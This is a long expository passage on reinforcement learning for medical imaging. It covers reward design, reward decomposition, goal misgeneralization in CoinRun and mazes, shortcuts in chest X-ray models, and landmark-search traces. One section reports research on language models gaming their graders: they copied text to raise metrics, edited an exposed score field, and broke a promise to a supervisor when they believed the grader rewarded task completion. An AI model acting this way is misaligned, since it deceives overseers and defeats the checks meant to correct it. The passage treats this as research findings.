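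They also compared the agent with a much simpler method, applying probability thresholds to the supervised network's output. Ten experts supplied both the rewards and the thresholds, such as the chance of cancer above which they would cut a lesion out. When the only choices were to dismiss or excise, the supervised network with thresholds excised 88.9% of the malignant and precancerous lesions and the agent 88.0%, compared with 78.2% for the supervised network without adjusted thresholds. When local treatment was also an option, the network with thresholds chose the wrong management for 5.2% of these lesions and the agent for 13.4%.

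These results make sense if the answer for one image has no effect on the next. A reward table then amounts to a set of thresholds, like the 20% in the invented example, and a person can apply those thresholds directly to a supervised network. Barata and colleagues point out that this doesn't require retraining.

The agent did best when each episode contained all the lesions of one patient. The 7,375 lesions, from 524 people, included 55 early melanomas. The agent would have removed 34 of these and monitored 11, while the ordinary thresholds would have removed 14. Lower thresholds would have removed 27, but they would also have removed more than three harmless lesions from each of 98 patients, compared with 23 patients for the agent.

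Part of the agent's behaviour here is easy to trace to the rewards. The experts set only a moderate penalty for monitoring a melanoma, and the agent chose to monitor many lesions, including 3,045 harmless ones. But the agent had also trained on other parts of the same collection, and its input compared each lesion with the patient's other lesions. The thresholds used the original network's probabilities and had neither advantage, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference between the agent's results and theirs.

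### Splitting the reward into parts

A Q-value combines everything the agent expects to gain and lose in one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting the reward into named parts and training the agent to predict a separate Q-value for each. The separate values add up to the ordinary one:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

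To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, a program subtracts the two sets of values part by part. On the tumour board, the reward divides naturally into the +1 for being on the tumour, the −0.5 for moves outside it and the −2 for standing still outside it. Suppose the agent is in the corner, with the tumour two moves to the right as before. It can set off now or wait one step and then set off. The correct values are:

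| Part of the reward | Move right | Stay one step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tumour | 17.209 | 16.219 | +0.990 |
| Moves outside the tumour | −0.500 | −0.495 | −0.005 |
| Standing still outside the tumour | 0 | −2.000 | +2.000 |
| Total | 16.709 | 13.724 | +2.985 |

Moving right is better by 2.985, and two thirds of that comes from avoiding the penalty for standing still. Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a "minimal sufficient explanation", the shortest list of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, avoiding the penalty is enough by itself, so the shortest explanation for the move would not mention the tumour, even though the agent is moving towards it.

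The researchers found something similar in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The separate Q-values showed that, near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards the designers had added to guide learning, such as those for low speed and closeness to the pad. The researchers had expected avoiding a crash to matter most there. The written reward lists all these parts, but it does not show which matter at a given moment.

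Separate Q-values can also mislead. One older training method calculates each part's Q-value as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that part alone. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way kept walking into a wall just below a treasure, because its Q-value for gold was calculated as if it would collect the gold next, which it never did. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method instead calculates every part's Q-value as if the agent will take the action with the best total. They proved that a table of Q-values trained this way settles on the correct values, and in the grid game a neural network came very close to them. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues later extended the idea to actor-critic methods to help designers find out why learning fails.

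*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this helps people with no training in AI. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decision points. The agent's reward had six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it. One group received no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the Q-value for each part of the reward, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

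Participants who saw the bars gave better descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012), although only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none. The bars also showed that the agent's Q-values wrongly included large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random. Eight participants noticed this error, all of whom had seen the bars.

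The bars helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict its choices, which is the stricter test of understanding. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing, and at one such point everyone who had only the bars was wrong. At three other points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some participants seem to have been overwhelmed, while those without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

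Saulières classes reward decomposition among the methods that explain single actions. If an imaging agent earns +1 for a correct class and −1 for a wrong one, its reward has little to decompose. Barata and colleagues' reward table would suit the method better, because separate Q-values for each kind of mistake could show a dermatologist how much of a recommendation to cut out a mole came from the risk of missing a melanoma. These Q-values would still be outputs of a neural network, and they would not show which part of the image made that risk seem high.

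### What people write for a supervised network

People also write down what they want from a supervised network. Barata and colleagues trained theirs with a loss called weighted cross-entropy, which for each image is

loss = −w × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct diagnosis, and w is the weight the designers choose for that diagnosis. If the network gives a melanoma a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6 with a weight of 1 and 8.0 with a weight of 5. Barata and colleagues based the weights on how common each diagnosis was. A dermatologist could read a list of seven weights as easily as a reward table, and could ask for a higher weight for melanoma. Knox and colleagues note that a cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, and that their checks also apply to other measures of performance.

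For some tasks, an agent's reward and a supervised network's loss are almost the same. An agent that searches for an anatomical landmark usually receives, at each step, a reward equal to the distance it has moved closer to a point marked by an expert. If it starts 40 mm away and moves to 30, 15 and then 2 mm, it receives 10, 15 and 13. The total is 38, which is the starting distance minus the final one. Without discounting, maximizing the total reward therefore minimizes the agent's final distance from the expert's point. A supervised network can use the same distance as its loss.

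*A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis* describes a reward that contains slightly more information than the labels. Its agents move around an image before giving a diagnosis. They earn +1 for the correct class and −1 for a wrong one, as in Stember and Shalu's classification of brain scans, but they also lose 0.01 for every move. If we again ignore discounting, another move is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than half a percentage point. A reader can therefore learn something from the reward about how the designers balanced speed against accuracy, which they could not learn from the labels alone.

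The best remaining argument for rewards is that they can penalize outcomes of a whole sequence of decisions, such as the number of scans a patient has or the number of harmless moles a surgeon removes. A loss for single images does not normally include these. But a penalty in the reward may not have the expected effect. Huang, Ji and Cheng (2026), in *Intelligent vulnerability assessment system for college students mental health*, trained agents on simulated student records to raise an alert when someone was at risk. One reward included terms for cost and timeliness, and another rewarded only accuracy. The more elaborate reward did not produce earlier alerts, as anyone reading it would have expected, and the simpler one led to far fewer escalations. An agent can also learn a goal that differs from its reward.

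Like the tumour board's reward, the medical rewards are also unavailable for a new patient. Calculating them requires knowing whether the patient will turn out to have cancer, or having a confirmed diagnosis of the skin lesion, often from a pathologist.

Like a loss and a set of labels, a written reward therefore explains what a system was trained to do, but not what in a particular scan caused its output. The invented skin table shows a dermatologist why a 30% chance of melanoma is enough for the answer "melanoma", but not why one mole has a 30% chance and the mole next to it 2%. In Barata and colleagues' system, that difference comes from features computed by the supervised network, so the dermatologist would still have to interpret the network's weights, a difficulty the rewards were supposed to make up for.

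## Why the reward does not fix what the agent learns

Many different policies can earn the same reward on a limited set of training images, yet behave quite differently on new ones. Training does not favour a policy that recognises tumours over one that earns just as much in some other way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem underspecification, meaning that the training objective leaves open how the system should solve the task, and applies the term to both supervised losses and rewards.

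### An agent that ignores the image

An invented example shows how well an agent could do on the 4 × 4 tumour board without using the image. Suppose every slice contains a square lesion 60 pixels wide. Its left and top edges are each equally likely to fall anywhere between pixels 30 and 150, independently of each other. On every slice the agent moves right once, moves down once and then stays still. It always finishes in the block that is second from the left and second from the top, which covers pixels 60 to 120 in both directions.

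The lesion overlaps this block horizontally whenever its left edge lies before pixel 120, which is true for 90 of the 120 possible pixels, a probability of 0.75. The vertical probability is the same, so the agent scores a hit with probability 0.75², or about 56%.

Stember and Shalu's supervised network had to place a point inside the tumour. A fixed point at the centre of the slice (pixel 120 in both directions) lies inside the invented lesion only if both edges fall between 60 and 120. Each edge does so with a probability of 0.5, so the point succeeds 25% of the time. Neither system has learned anything about tumours, but under the block rule one scores more than twice as high as the other.

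The size of the lesion also matters. If lesions of other sizes are spread evenly over the same area, from pixel 30 to pixel 210, the results are:

| Width of lesion | Always stop in the same block | Always mark the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 41% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 56% | 25% |
| 75 pixels | 73% | 51% |

These figures are only an illustration, since real tumours are not square or evenly spread. But they show why the 2022 study's 70% is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind, which the paper does not report. Stember and Shalu argue that 21 hits out of 30 are "very unlikely due to chance". With 60-pixel lesions, the agent that ignores the image would get at least 21 hits in about 9% of test sets of that size. Stember and Shalu got 70% again after swapping their training and test slices, and the same agent would do as well on two separate sets less than 1% of the time. With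 75-pixel lesions, though, 70% would be an ordinary result for that agent.

The tumour-board reward penalises this behaviour if the training slices are varied enough. On a slice where the agent stops in the wrong block, its return is about −33, compared with around +16 for an agent that finds the tumour. But if all 30 training tumours overlapped the second block, always stopping there could earn as much as recognising the tumour. A large network might also memorise the 30 slices and recall each tumour's location from the shape of the skull. It would earn full reward in training, but what it had memorised would not help it find a new patient's tumour.

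### Wrong aims, exploited flaws and wrong goals

An RL agent can behave badly because its reward is based on the wrong aim. The tumour board gives +1 for any overlap, so an agent gets the same reward for touching the edge of a tumour as for covering the middle. If a surgeon needed the middle, an agent that touched only the edge would get full reward but be no use to the surgeon.

Sometimes the designers' aim is sound, but the agent exploits a flaw in how they specified it, such as the missing rule about the edge of the tumour board. Alansary, Oktay and colleagues (2019) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Agents for Anatomical Landmark Detection* that RL agents "can easily overfit the specified reward" and produce unexpected results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned to copy text because this raised their score on automatic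 metrics, or to change a score field the researchers had left exposed. In some cases the models' normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a person checking only that score would have missed the problem.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a loss of ability. In a new setting, an agent that has lost its ability gets stuck or wanders, while one with the wrong goal still acts competently but ends up in the wrong place.

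Researchers can tell these failures apart by calculating the reward on a new case whose correct answer is known. The reward is at fault if the agent earns a high reward for something clinicians dislike, but if it earns a low reward while still acting purposefully, it has probably learned the wrong goal. Reading the reward function may reveal a wrong aim or an exploitable flaw, but not goal misgeneralization, because the reward is correct in that case.

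### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The reward is very easy to read, because the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

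The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out how completely it ignored the coin, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin seems to have influenced it somewhat. A similar baseline would help with the tumour board.

The researchers could not tell from the original levels whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall, so they made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The network also had a critic, whose predictions of future reward were highest when the agent was at the wall. Across 950 images, these predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The agent's moves and the critic's predictions therefore pointed to two different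 goals, neither of which was the coin. A DQN chooses its actions directly from its Q-values, so the two cannot mismatch in this way, but its Q-values could still be high for the wrong reason.

In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not require the agent to distinguish colour from shape, so neither choice was clearly a mistake, and a person who knew the reward exactly could not have worked out whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

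### Later work on what agents learn to pursue

Varying the coin's position during training helped in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

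Training on a few levels where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training levels separate the two goals in this way. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly may earn nothing on those levels, but its average return falls by at most 0.01. Training never finds the perfect policy exactly, so it may stop at a policy that is 0.01 short of the best. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that such a policy can pursue the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

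They then trained agents on three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse tended to go to that corner wherever the cheese was, unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was about the same in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in the third game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that focus training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return it achieved. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training includes more of those levels. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the available levels. The real versions usually needed fewer separating levels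 than standard training, but still failed when these were too rare. One did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests game because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

A developer could calculate regret exactly on the tumour board, since the expert's mask shows how much the best policy would earn on each training slice. Finding the right slices would be harder, because if every scan came from one scanner, no method of selecting scans could teach the agent to ignore that scanner's marks. The developer could also try an approach from *CoinRun (2023)*, where the agent kept learning without rewards on levels with the coin in new places, and came to pursue the coin. In medical imaging, this would mean further training on unlabelled scans from the hospital that wants to use the system.

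An agent's earlier training also affects what it learns to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most agents were trained to find one object first and then trained to find another. Brown and Young then tested which object each agent reached first in 276 pairs. Features of the first training object often continued to attract an agent after training on the second, even if the two objects had nothing in common. Swapping the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably.

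Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. A model that used each agent's training history could predict these preferences fairly well, but someone who knew only the final reward would have lacked much of the information needed. The same could be true of medical systems that start from a network trained on other images.

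Large language models may also learn the goal of doing whatever their grader, the program that scores them, rewards. Such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

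*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested how beliefs about the grader affected versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during an RL run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On harmless choices of coding style, later versions also followed the grader's preference more on average, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tests.

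Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would remove this goal, since a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well everywhere. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model, suggests that variety could even make such behaviour more likely. This does not apply to the small networks on the tumour board, which have no concept of a grader, but it matters more for the vision-language models that some medical researchers now train with rewards.

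### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Supervised networks have a similar problem. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This helped in training because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied partly on cues such as text markers on the X-ray, and were much less accurate on images from new hospitals. In both cases the network could learn the wrong thing from correct labels, much as the CoinRun agent did from a correct reward.

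Shortcuts are still a concern in newer supervised models. Fel and colleagues trained networks on a version of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the diagnosis. The original labels and loss did not rule out relying on that feature, so they added a training penalty that discouraged it. Accuracy then reached the highest attainable level even on the group of images where the network did worst. To apply the penalty, they first had to identify the feature inside the network, which they did partly automatically.

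An RL agent may have an advantage because it takes many different routes through each training image. If developers start it from random positions, it cannot succeed by memorising a single route. An agent that sees only a small area around its current position may also find it harder to rely on where tumours usually occur. But exploring does not change the scans. If one scanner leaves a mark on every image with a tumour, the mark will be there whichever route the agent takes, and using it will earn the same reward as recognising the tumour.

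A direct test would be to train a supervised network and an RL agent to similar accuracy on the same images, containing a known shortcut, and then test both with the shortcut removed. Stember and Shalu did not do this, and left a comparison across hospitals to future work. The nearest test is in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* by Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), which compares a vision-language model before and after RL. They started from MedGemma, a model already trained on medical data, and gave it supervised training on 2,000 chest X-rays with written reasoning, then RL on another 1,000. During RL, the model produced four answers for each X-ray, and training favoured those with a reward above the average of the four. The reward depended mainly on how closely the model's list of findings matched the correct one.

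Berger and colleagues tested each version on X-rays from CheXpert and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored the answers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed findings and false alarms, and weights each type of finding equally. After RL, the score rose from 0.282 to 0.346 on CheXpert but fell from 0.299 to 0.243 on the NIH images. The researchers concluded that RL had fitted the model to the benchmark and made it rely less on features that carry over between hospitals.

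The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the two headline figures suggest. The CheXpert test covered 14 types of finding and the NIH test only nine. Averaging the published CheXpert scores over the same nine types gives a much smaller gain:

| Test | Original model | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, all 14 types | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| CheXpert, the nine shared types | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
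| NIH, the same nine types | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |

About two thirds of the overall gain on CheXpert came from one finding, lung opacity, which the NIH test did not include. RL also returned the NIH score to exactly what it was before any of this training, so RL may have undone a benefit of the supervised stage without teaching the model a new shortcut.

Both tests used images from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The main difference between the tests was that CheXpert used the same labelling scheme as the training images, while the NIH used another. Berger and colleagues think RL fitted the model to the training images' scheme, which is plausible, but they did not isolate a particular cue or continue supervised training for comparison. The study therefore does not show that RL causes more shortcuts than supervised training, though it gives a reason not to assume that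 RL prevents them.

*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs? (2026)* found that RL mainly made medical vision-language models more consistent at producing answers they could already give some of the time, while supervised training extended what they could do. If a model already uses a shortcut that leads to correct answers, RL could well reinforce it.

### The reward as a standard

A known reward can help people notice when an agent goes wrong. Langosco and colleagues could recognise their agent's failure because they knew that only the coin earned points. On annotated scans, people can also use the reward to find when a failure begins. If an agent reaches a tumour on its third move and leaves on its fifth, its reward changes from +1 to −0.5 on the fifth move. A network that outputs a single pair of coordinates has only one error to examine.

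Researchers can compare an agent's behavior with its reward and a supervised network's output with the label, but neither the reward nor the label is available for a new patient. Outside training, Alansary and colleagues did not know the landmark's true position and could not use it to check whether their agents had arrived, so they had to stop the agents when they began to move back and forth around a point.

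Even with annotations, the standard only helps if some of the test cases separate the right goal from the wrong one. The CoinRun agent would have looked fine on any number of levels with the coin at the end. Test scans from the hospital that supplied the training scans might also fail to reveal a shortcut that works at that hospital. A low reward shows that something has gone wrong, but not what the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues knew the reward throughout, but they had to let the agent run through the wall to find out that it was simply heading right.

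## What a step-by-step record of actions shows

Stember and Shalu used the rewards to argue for interpretability, but a supporter could use the action trace instead. Unlike the reward function, a trace is specific to one patient's images, and the agent produces it even when nobody knows the right answer. Some of the longest traces in medical imaging come from agents that look for anatomical landmarks, such as the point where the carotid artery divides. Doctors and software use these landmarks to take measurements and align scans.

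### How a landmark agent searches

In 2016, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, in *An Artificial Agent for Anatomical Landmark Detection in Medical Images*, trained DQNs to find landmarks in MRI and ultrasound images of the heart and in CT scans of the head and neck. On a two-dimensional image, a search runs like this:

1. The program puts the agent on a random pixel.
2. The network receives a window of 60 × 60 pixels centred on the agent, and nothing from the rest of the image.
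3. It outputs four Q-values, one each for moving a single pixel up, down, left or right, and the agent makes the move with the highest.
4. The window shifts with the agent, and the network outputs four new Q-values.
5. When the agent starts going back and forth between two neighbouring pixels, the program stops the search and reports that spot as the landmark.

The agent needs the last rule because it has no stop action. During training, it received the distance-based reward described earlier, here measured in pixels.

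The agents were accurate, with an average error of 1.8 mm on test images for both the centre of the heart's left ventricle and the point where the carotid artery divides. The median error for the carotid artery was only 0.8 mm, so a few searches must have ended much further away. Ghesu and colleagues also wanted speed, and their searches were about 80 times faster in two dimensions than scanning the whole image with a similar network. They did not present the agent's path as an explanation of its decisions, but they found a use for the Q-values.

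With this reward, a Q-value is roughly a measure of distance. The discount factor was 0.9, so an agent that is d pixels from the landmark in a straight line, and walks directly to it, collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵈ⁻¹

This comes to 1 for one pixel, 1.9 for two and 4.1 for five, if the count ends when the agent arrives. Ghesu and colleagues therefore treated a detection as highly confident if the largest Q-value at the final position was below 1, meaning that the network predicted a landmark less than a pixel away. They also ran trained agents on 100 heart scans that did not contain the landmark. In these scans, the agents went back and forth at points where the largest Q-value was above 4, so the network was still predicting a landmark about five pixels away when the search ended. A program can detect that contradiction without access to the correct answer.

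It is a useful warning sign, though the test was fairly easy. The 100 scans showed the heart along its long axis, while the MRI images in the training set showed it across the short axis. The agents were therefore tested on an unfamiliar view rather than a familiar one with the landmark missing. The paper doesn't report how many of the agents' wrong answers had a Q-value below 1, which a radiologist would need to know before relying on the threshold.

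### A trace of five steps

Suppose the landmark is at pixel (50, 40), counting from the left and top, and the agent has reached (47, 39). The Q-values below are invented, but they are close to what a perfectly trained agent would output under these rules.

| Step | Position | Up | Down | Left | Right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (47, 39) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | **2.7** | Right |
| 2 | (48, 39) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | **2.0** | Right |
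| 3 | (49, 39) | 1.0 | **1.3** | 1.0 | 1.2 | Down |
| 4 | (49, 40) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **1.0** | Right |
| 5 | (50, 40) | −0.2 | −0.2 | **−0.1** | −0.2 | Left |

The last move takes the agent back to (49, 40), where it will turn right again, so the program stops the search. A reader can follow the whole route and see that some choices were close. At the first step, for example, moving down was worth almost as much as moving right.

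The largest Q-value here falls from 2.7 to −0.1 as the agent approaches its target, because less reward remains to collect. This is easy to misread, since people are used to confidence scores that rise as a system becomes more certain. Alansary and colleagues saw the same fall in their agents, so when an agent alternated between positions at the end of a search, they chose the one with the lower Q-value.

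Set against the four questions that an explanation may answer, the trace provides:

| Question | What the trace provides |
|---|---|
| What was the system trained to do? | No answer without the reward function |
| What did it do on this scan? | A complete answer |
| What in this scan caused it to do that? | The area that the network could see, but not what mattered within it |
| What will it do on a different scan? | No direct answer |

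The trace is a faithful record in one important respect. The agent's final position is its starting point plus all its moves, so the recorded path is how it reached its output.

The trace does not show why the network gave "right" a value of 2.7 at the first step. The network may have responded to the muscular wall of the ventricle, the bright blood inside it, or some other structure that was usually three pixels from the landmark in the training images. All of these would give the same row of numbers. A heatmap for that step might help distinguish between these explanations.

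The window does narrow down what could have affected these moves, because the five windows in this trace cover only 63 × 61 pixels and nothing outside that area can have played a part. But Ghesu and colleagues rescaled their two-dimensional images to 2 mm per pixel, so each window is 120 mm wide and could contain most of a heart. The agent on the tumour board receives the entire slice at every step, so any part of the slice could affect its moves.

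### Searching again from other places

One path may reach the landmark by luck, but a program can easily repeat the search from other starting points. Ghesu and colleagues found that on random test images, typically more than 90% of the possible starting points led to the landmark. They showed this in a convergence map, which colours every pixel from which the agent reaches the landmark. They also mapped the Q-values across an image, and this map had a clear low point when the scan contained the landmark, but not otherwise.

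A convergence map shows what the agent would have done from other starting points, which a single trace doesn't show. On a new patient's scan nobody knows the right location, but a program can still check whether the searches end in the same place. If half of them end somewhere else, a radiologist has good reason to distrust the result. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every search uses the same network on the same scan, and a structure that looks like the landmark could mislead all of them.

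Alansary and colleagues ran each search from 19 starting points spread over the scan. Their agents moved through three-dimensional images in six directions, seeing a cube of 45 × 45 × 45 voxels, which are the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The researchers compared four versions of the DQN. They also compared agents that worked at a single scale with multi-scale agents, which began with large steps on a coarse version of the image and then switched to smaller steps on finer ones. The average errors of the best agents were:

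| Scan | Landmark | Best single-scale agent | Best multi-scale agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head ultrasound | Right cerebellum | 2.37 mm | 3.05 mm |
| | Left cerebellum | 2.73 mm | 2.79 mm |
| | Cavum septum pellucidum | 4.95 mm | 3.66 mm |
| Heart MRI | Apex | 7.17 mm | 4.42 mm |
| | Centre of the mitral valve | 8.33 mm | 5.20 mm |
| Brain MRI | Anterior commissure | 2.62 mm | 2.01 mm |
| | Posterior commissure | 2.03 mm | 1.86 mm |

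On the heart scans, the best multi-scale agents were about as close to the reference points as two human experts were to each other (5.79 mm for the apex and 5.30 mm for the valve). Different versions of the DQN performed best on different landmarks.

Some searches failed because they started in the air around the body. A person can see from the trace where the search began and whether it ever reached the patient. Alansary and colleagues suggested taking large steps at first, or starting several agents in different places and using the mean or median of their answers.

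In the brain results, a successful path may not reveal whether the agent recognised the landmark. The researchers had aligned all the brain scans beforehand, and the two commissures, which are small bundles of nerve fibres, were on average only about 2 mm from their mean positions. A program that ignored the scan and always reported the mean position would therefore have had an error of about 2 mm, much like the best agents. The agents can't have memorised that position as a coordinate, because they received no coordinates, but they could have learned to go to the usual spot relative to the surrounding brain without recognising the commissure itself. Nineteen paths that meet at one point would look the same either way. The heart and fetal landmarks varied much more from scan to scan, so always reporting the mean position would have worked badly there.

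### Supervised networks that move in steps

The landmark agent's path is an advantage over a supervised network that outputs coordinates in a single pass, but supervised networks can also search in steps. Once an expert has marked the landmark, the correct direction from any pixel follows from geometry. A training program can therefore label every position with its correct move and train a network on those labels, without rewards.

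In 2017, Xu and colleagues did this with a method inspired by Ghesu and colleagues' agent. As Alansary and colleagues describe it, the network takes in the whole image and assigns each pixel a direction towards the landmark. Anyone can follow the directions from any pixel, so the output contains the paths from every starting point. Alansary and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than an RL agent but needed too much computation for large three-dimensional scans. *Deep Learning-Based Regression and Classification for Automatic Landmark Localization in Medical Images* (2020) describes another supervised method, in which a network predicts how far its window is from the landmark, moves the window by that amount and repeats until the position settles.

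*Fast Multiple Landmark Localisation Using a Patch-based Iterative Network* (Li, Alansary and colleagues, 2018) describes a supervised network that closely resembles the agent. It was trained on windows from random positions, each labelled with the displacement to the landmark and the main direction of travel. On a new scan, the program places 19 points, moves each one repeatedly according to the network's output, and averages their final positions.

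A record of this search contains every position, a probability for each of the six directions and a predicted displacement along each axis. This record is arguably easier to read than the agent's trace, because a reader can understand "three pixels right and one down" directly but needs the discount factor to interpret a Q-value of 2.7. When Li and colleagues used only the directions and moved one pixel at a time, some points got stuck alternating between two opposite moves, much as the agent does at the end of a search.

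The two kinds of system have been compared on the cavum septum pellucidum, a fluid-filled space in the fetal brain, using ultrasound scans from 72 pregnancies:

| Method | Training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one pixel at a time, trained on directions only | Supervised | 7.53 mm |
| Ghesu and colleagues' single-scale agent, reimplemented | RL | 7.37 mm |
| Li and colleagues, using directions and displacements | Supervised | 5.47 mm |
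| Alansary and colleagues' best single-scale agent | RL | 4.95 mm |
| Alansary and colleagues' best multi-scale agent | RL | 3.66 mm |

Ghesu and colleagues' agent was almost exactly as accurate as the supervised network that moved most like it. Alansary and colleagues' best agent was 1.81 mm more accurate than the best supervised version, but most of that margin came from searching at several scales, which a supervised network could also do.

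The 5.47 mm and the 3.66 mm may also not come from the same test scans. Li and colleagues trained on 70% of the scans and tested on the rest. Alansary and colleagues report 21 training scans and 51 test scans, yet their table gives the same means and standard deviations for the older methods as Li and colleagues' paper. Alansary and colleagues may have accidentally swapped the two numbers, since 30% of the 72 scans is about 21. If they did not, the new agents and the older methods had different training and test sets, and the comparison is less reliable.

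The record of actions comes from searching in steps, not from training with rewards. A hospital that wanted a record of each search could therefore choose either a reinforcement learning agent or a supervised network that searches in steps.

### Agents that choose which regions to inspect

Rewards are more useful when nobody can label the correct next step. The right direction to a landmark follows from geometry, but no formula specifies which part of a scan a system should examine next before it makes a diagnosis. Several recent agents learn from rewards which regions to examine, and their paths look more like a radiologist's reading of a scan.

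The agent in *Reinforcing intra-operative tumour localisation with weak supervision from pre-operative appearances* (2026) moves a window through a CT scan. A separate network, trained beforehand, estimates the probability that the window contains tumour, and the reward is the change in this probability after each move. If a move raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent receives 0.4. Unlike the rewards on the tumour board, these rewards need no expert outline, so a program could calculate them for a new patient and add them to the trace. The final output combines the probabilities from the windows the agent visited, so it depends on the agent's path by design. But a person reading the trace would not know why the probability rose, because the reward comes from a neural network.

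*Policy to Assist Iteratively Local Segmentation* (2025) describes an agent for prostate MRI that chooses which type of image and which area to review next. The paper presents this as learning how radiologists inspect scans and reports "human-like and novel behaviors". But a segmentation network stood in for the radiologist during training, and the paper leaves work with real radiologists to future research.

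*MedEyes* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that its system achieves "breakthroughs in clinical interpretability". The system is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Given a medical image and a question, it selects a region, receives an enlarged crop of it, writes its reasoning, and then either selects another region or answers. According to the paper, this mirrors how expert clinicians search an image, as documented in eye-tracking studies.

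There is little evidence for this. Zhu and colleagues generated the "expert" search paths used in training by prompting another AI model, MedPLIB, to locate and analyse abnormal regions. They illustrate the system's path with heatmaps of its attention and one liver scan, on which it found the kidneys first and then used them to find the liver. Their other experiments mostly measure whether the answers were correct. They did not test whether replacing or removing the crops changed the answers, or ask clinicians to predict or judge the system's behaviour.

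The reward also makes the path harder to interpret. A tenth of its weight was a bonus for visiting several distinct, well-separated regions. A radiologist who sees the system examine three parts of a scan may think the decision depended on all three, when the bonus may have caused one of the visits. A person has to know the reward to read this trace properly, and even then can't tell which visits the bonus caused.

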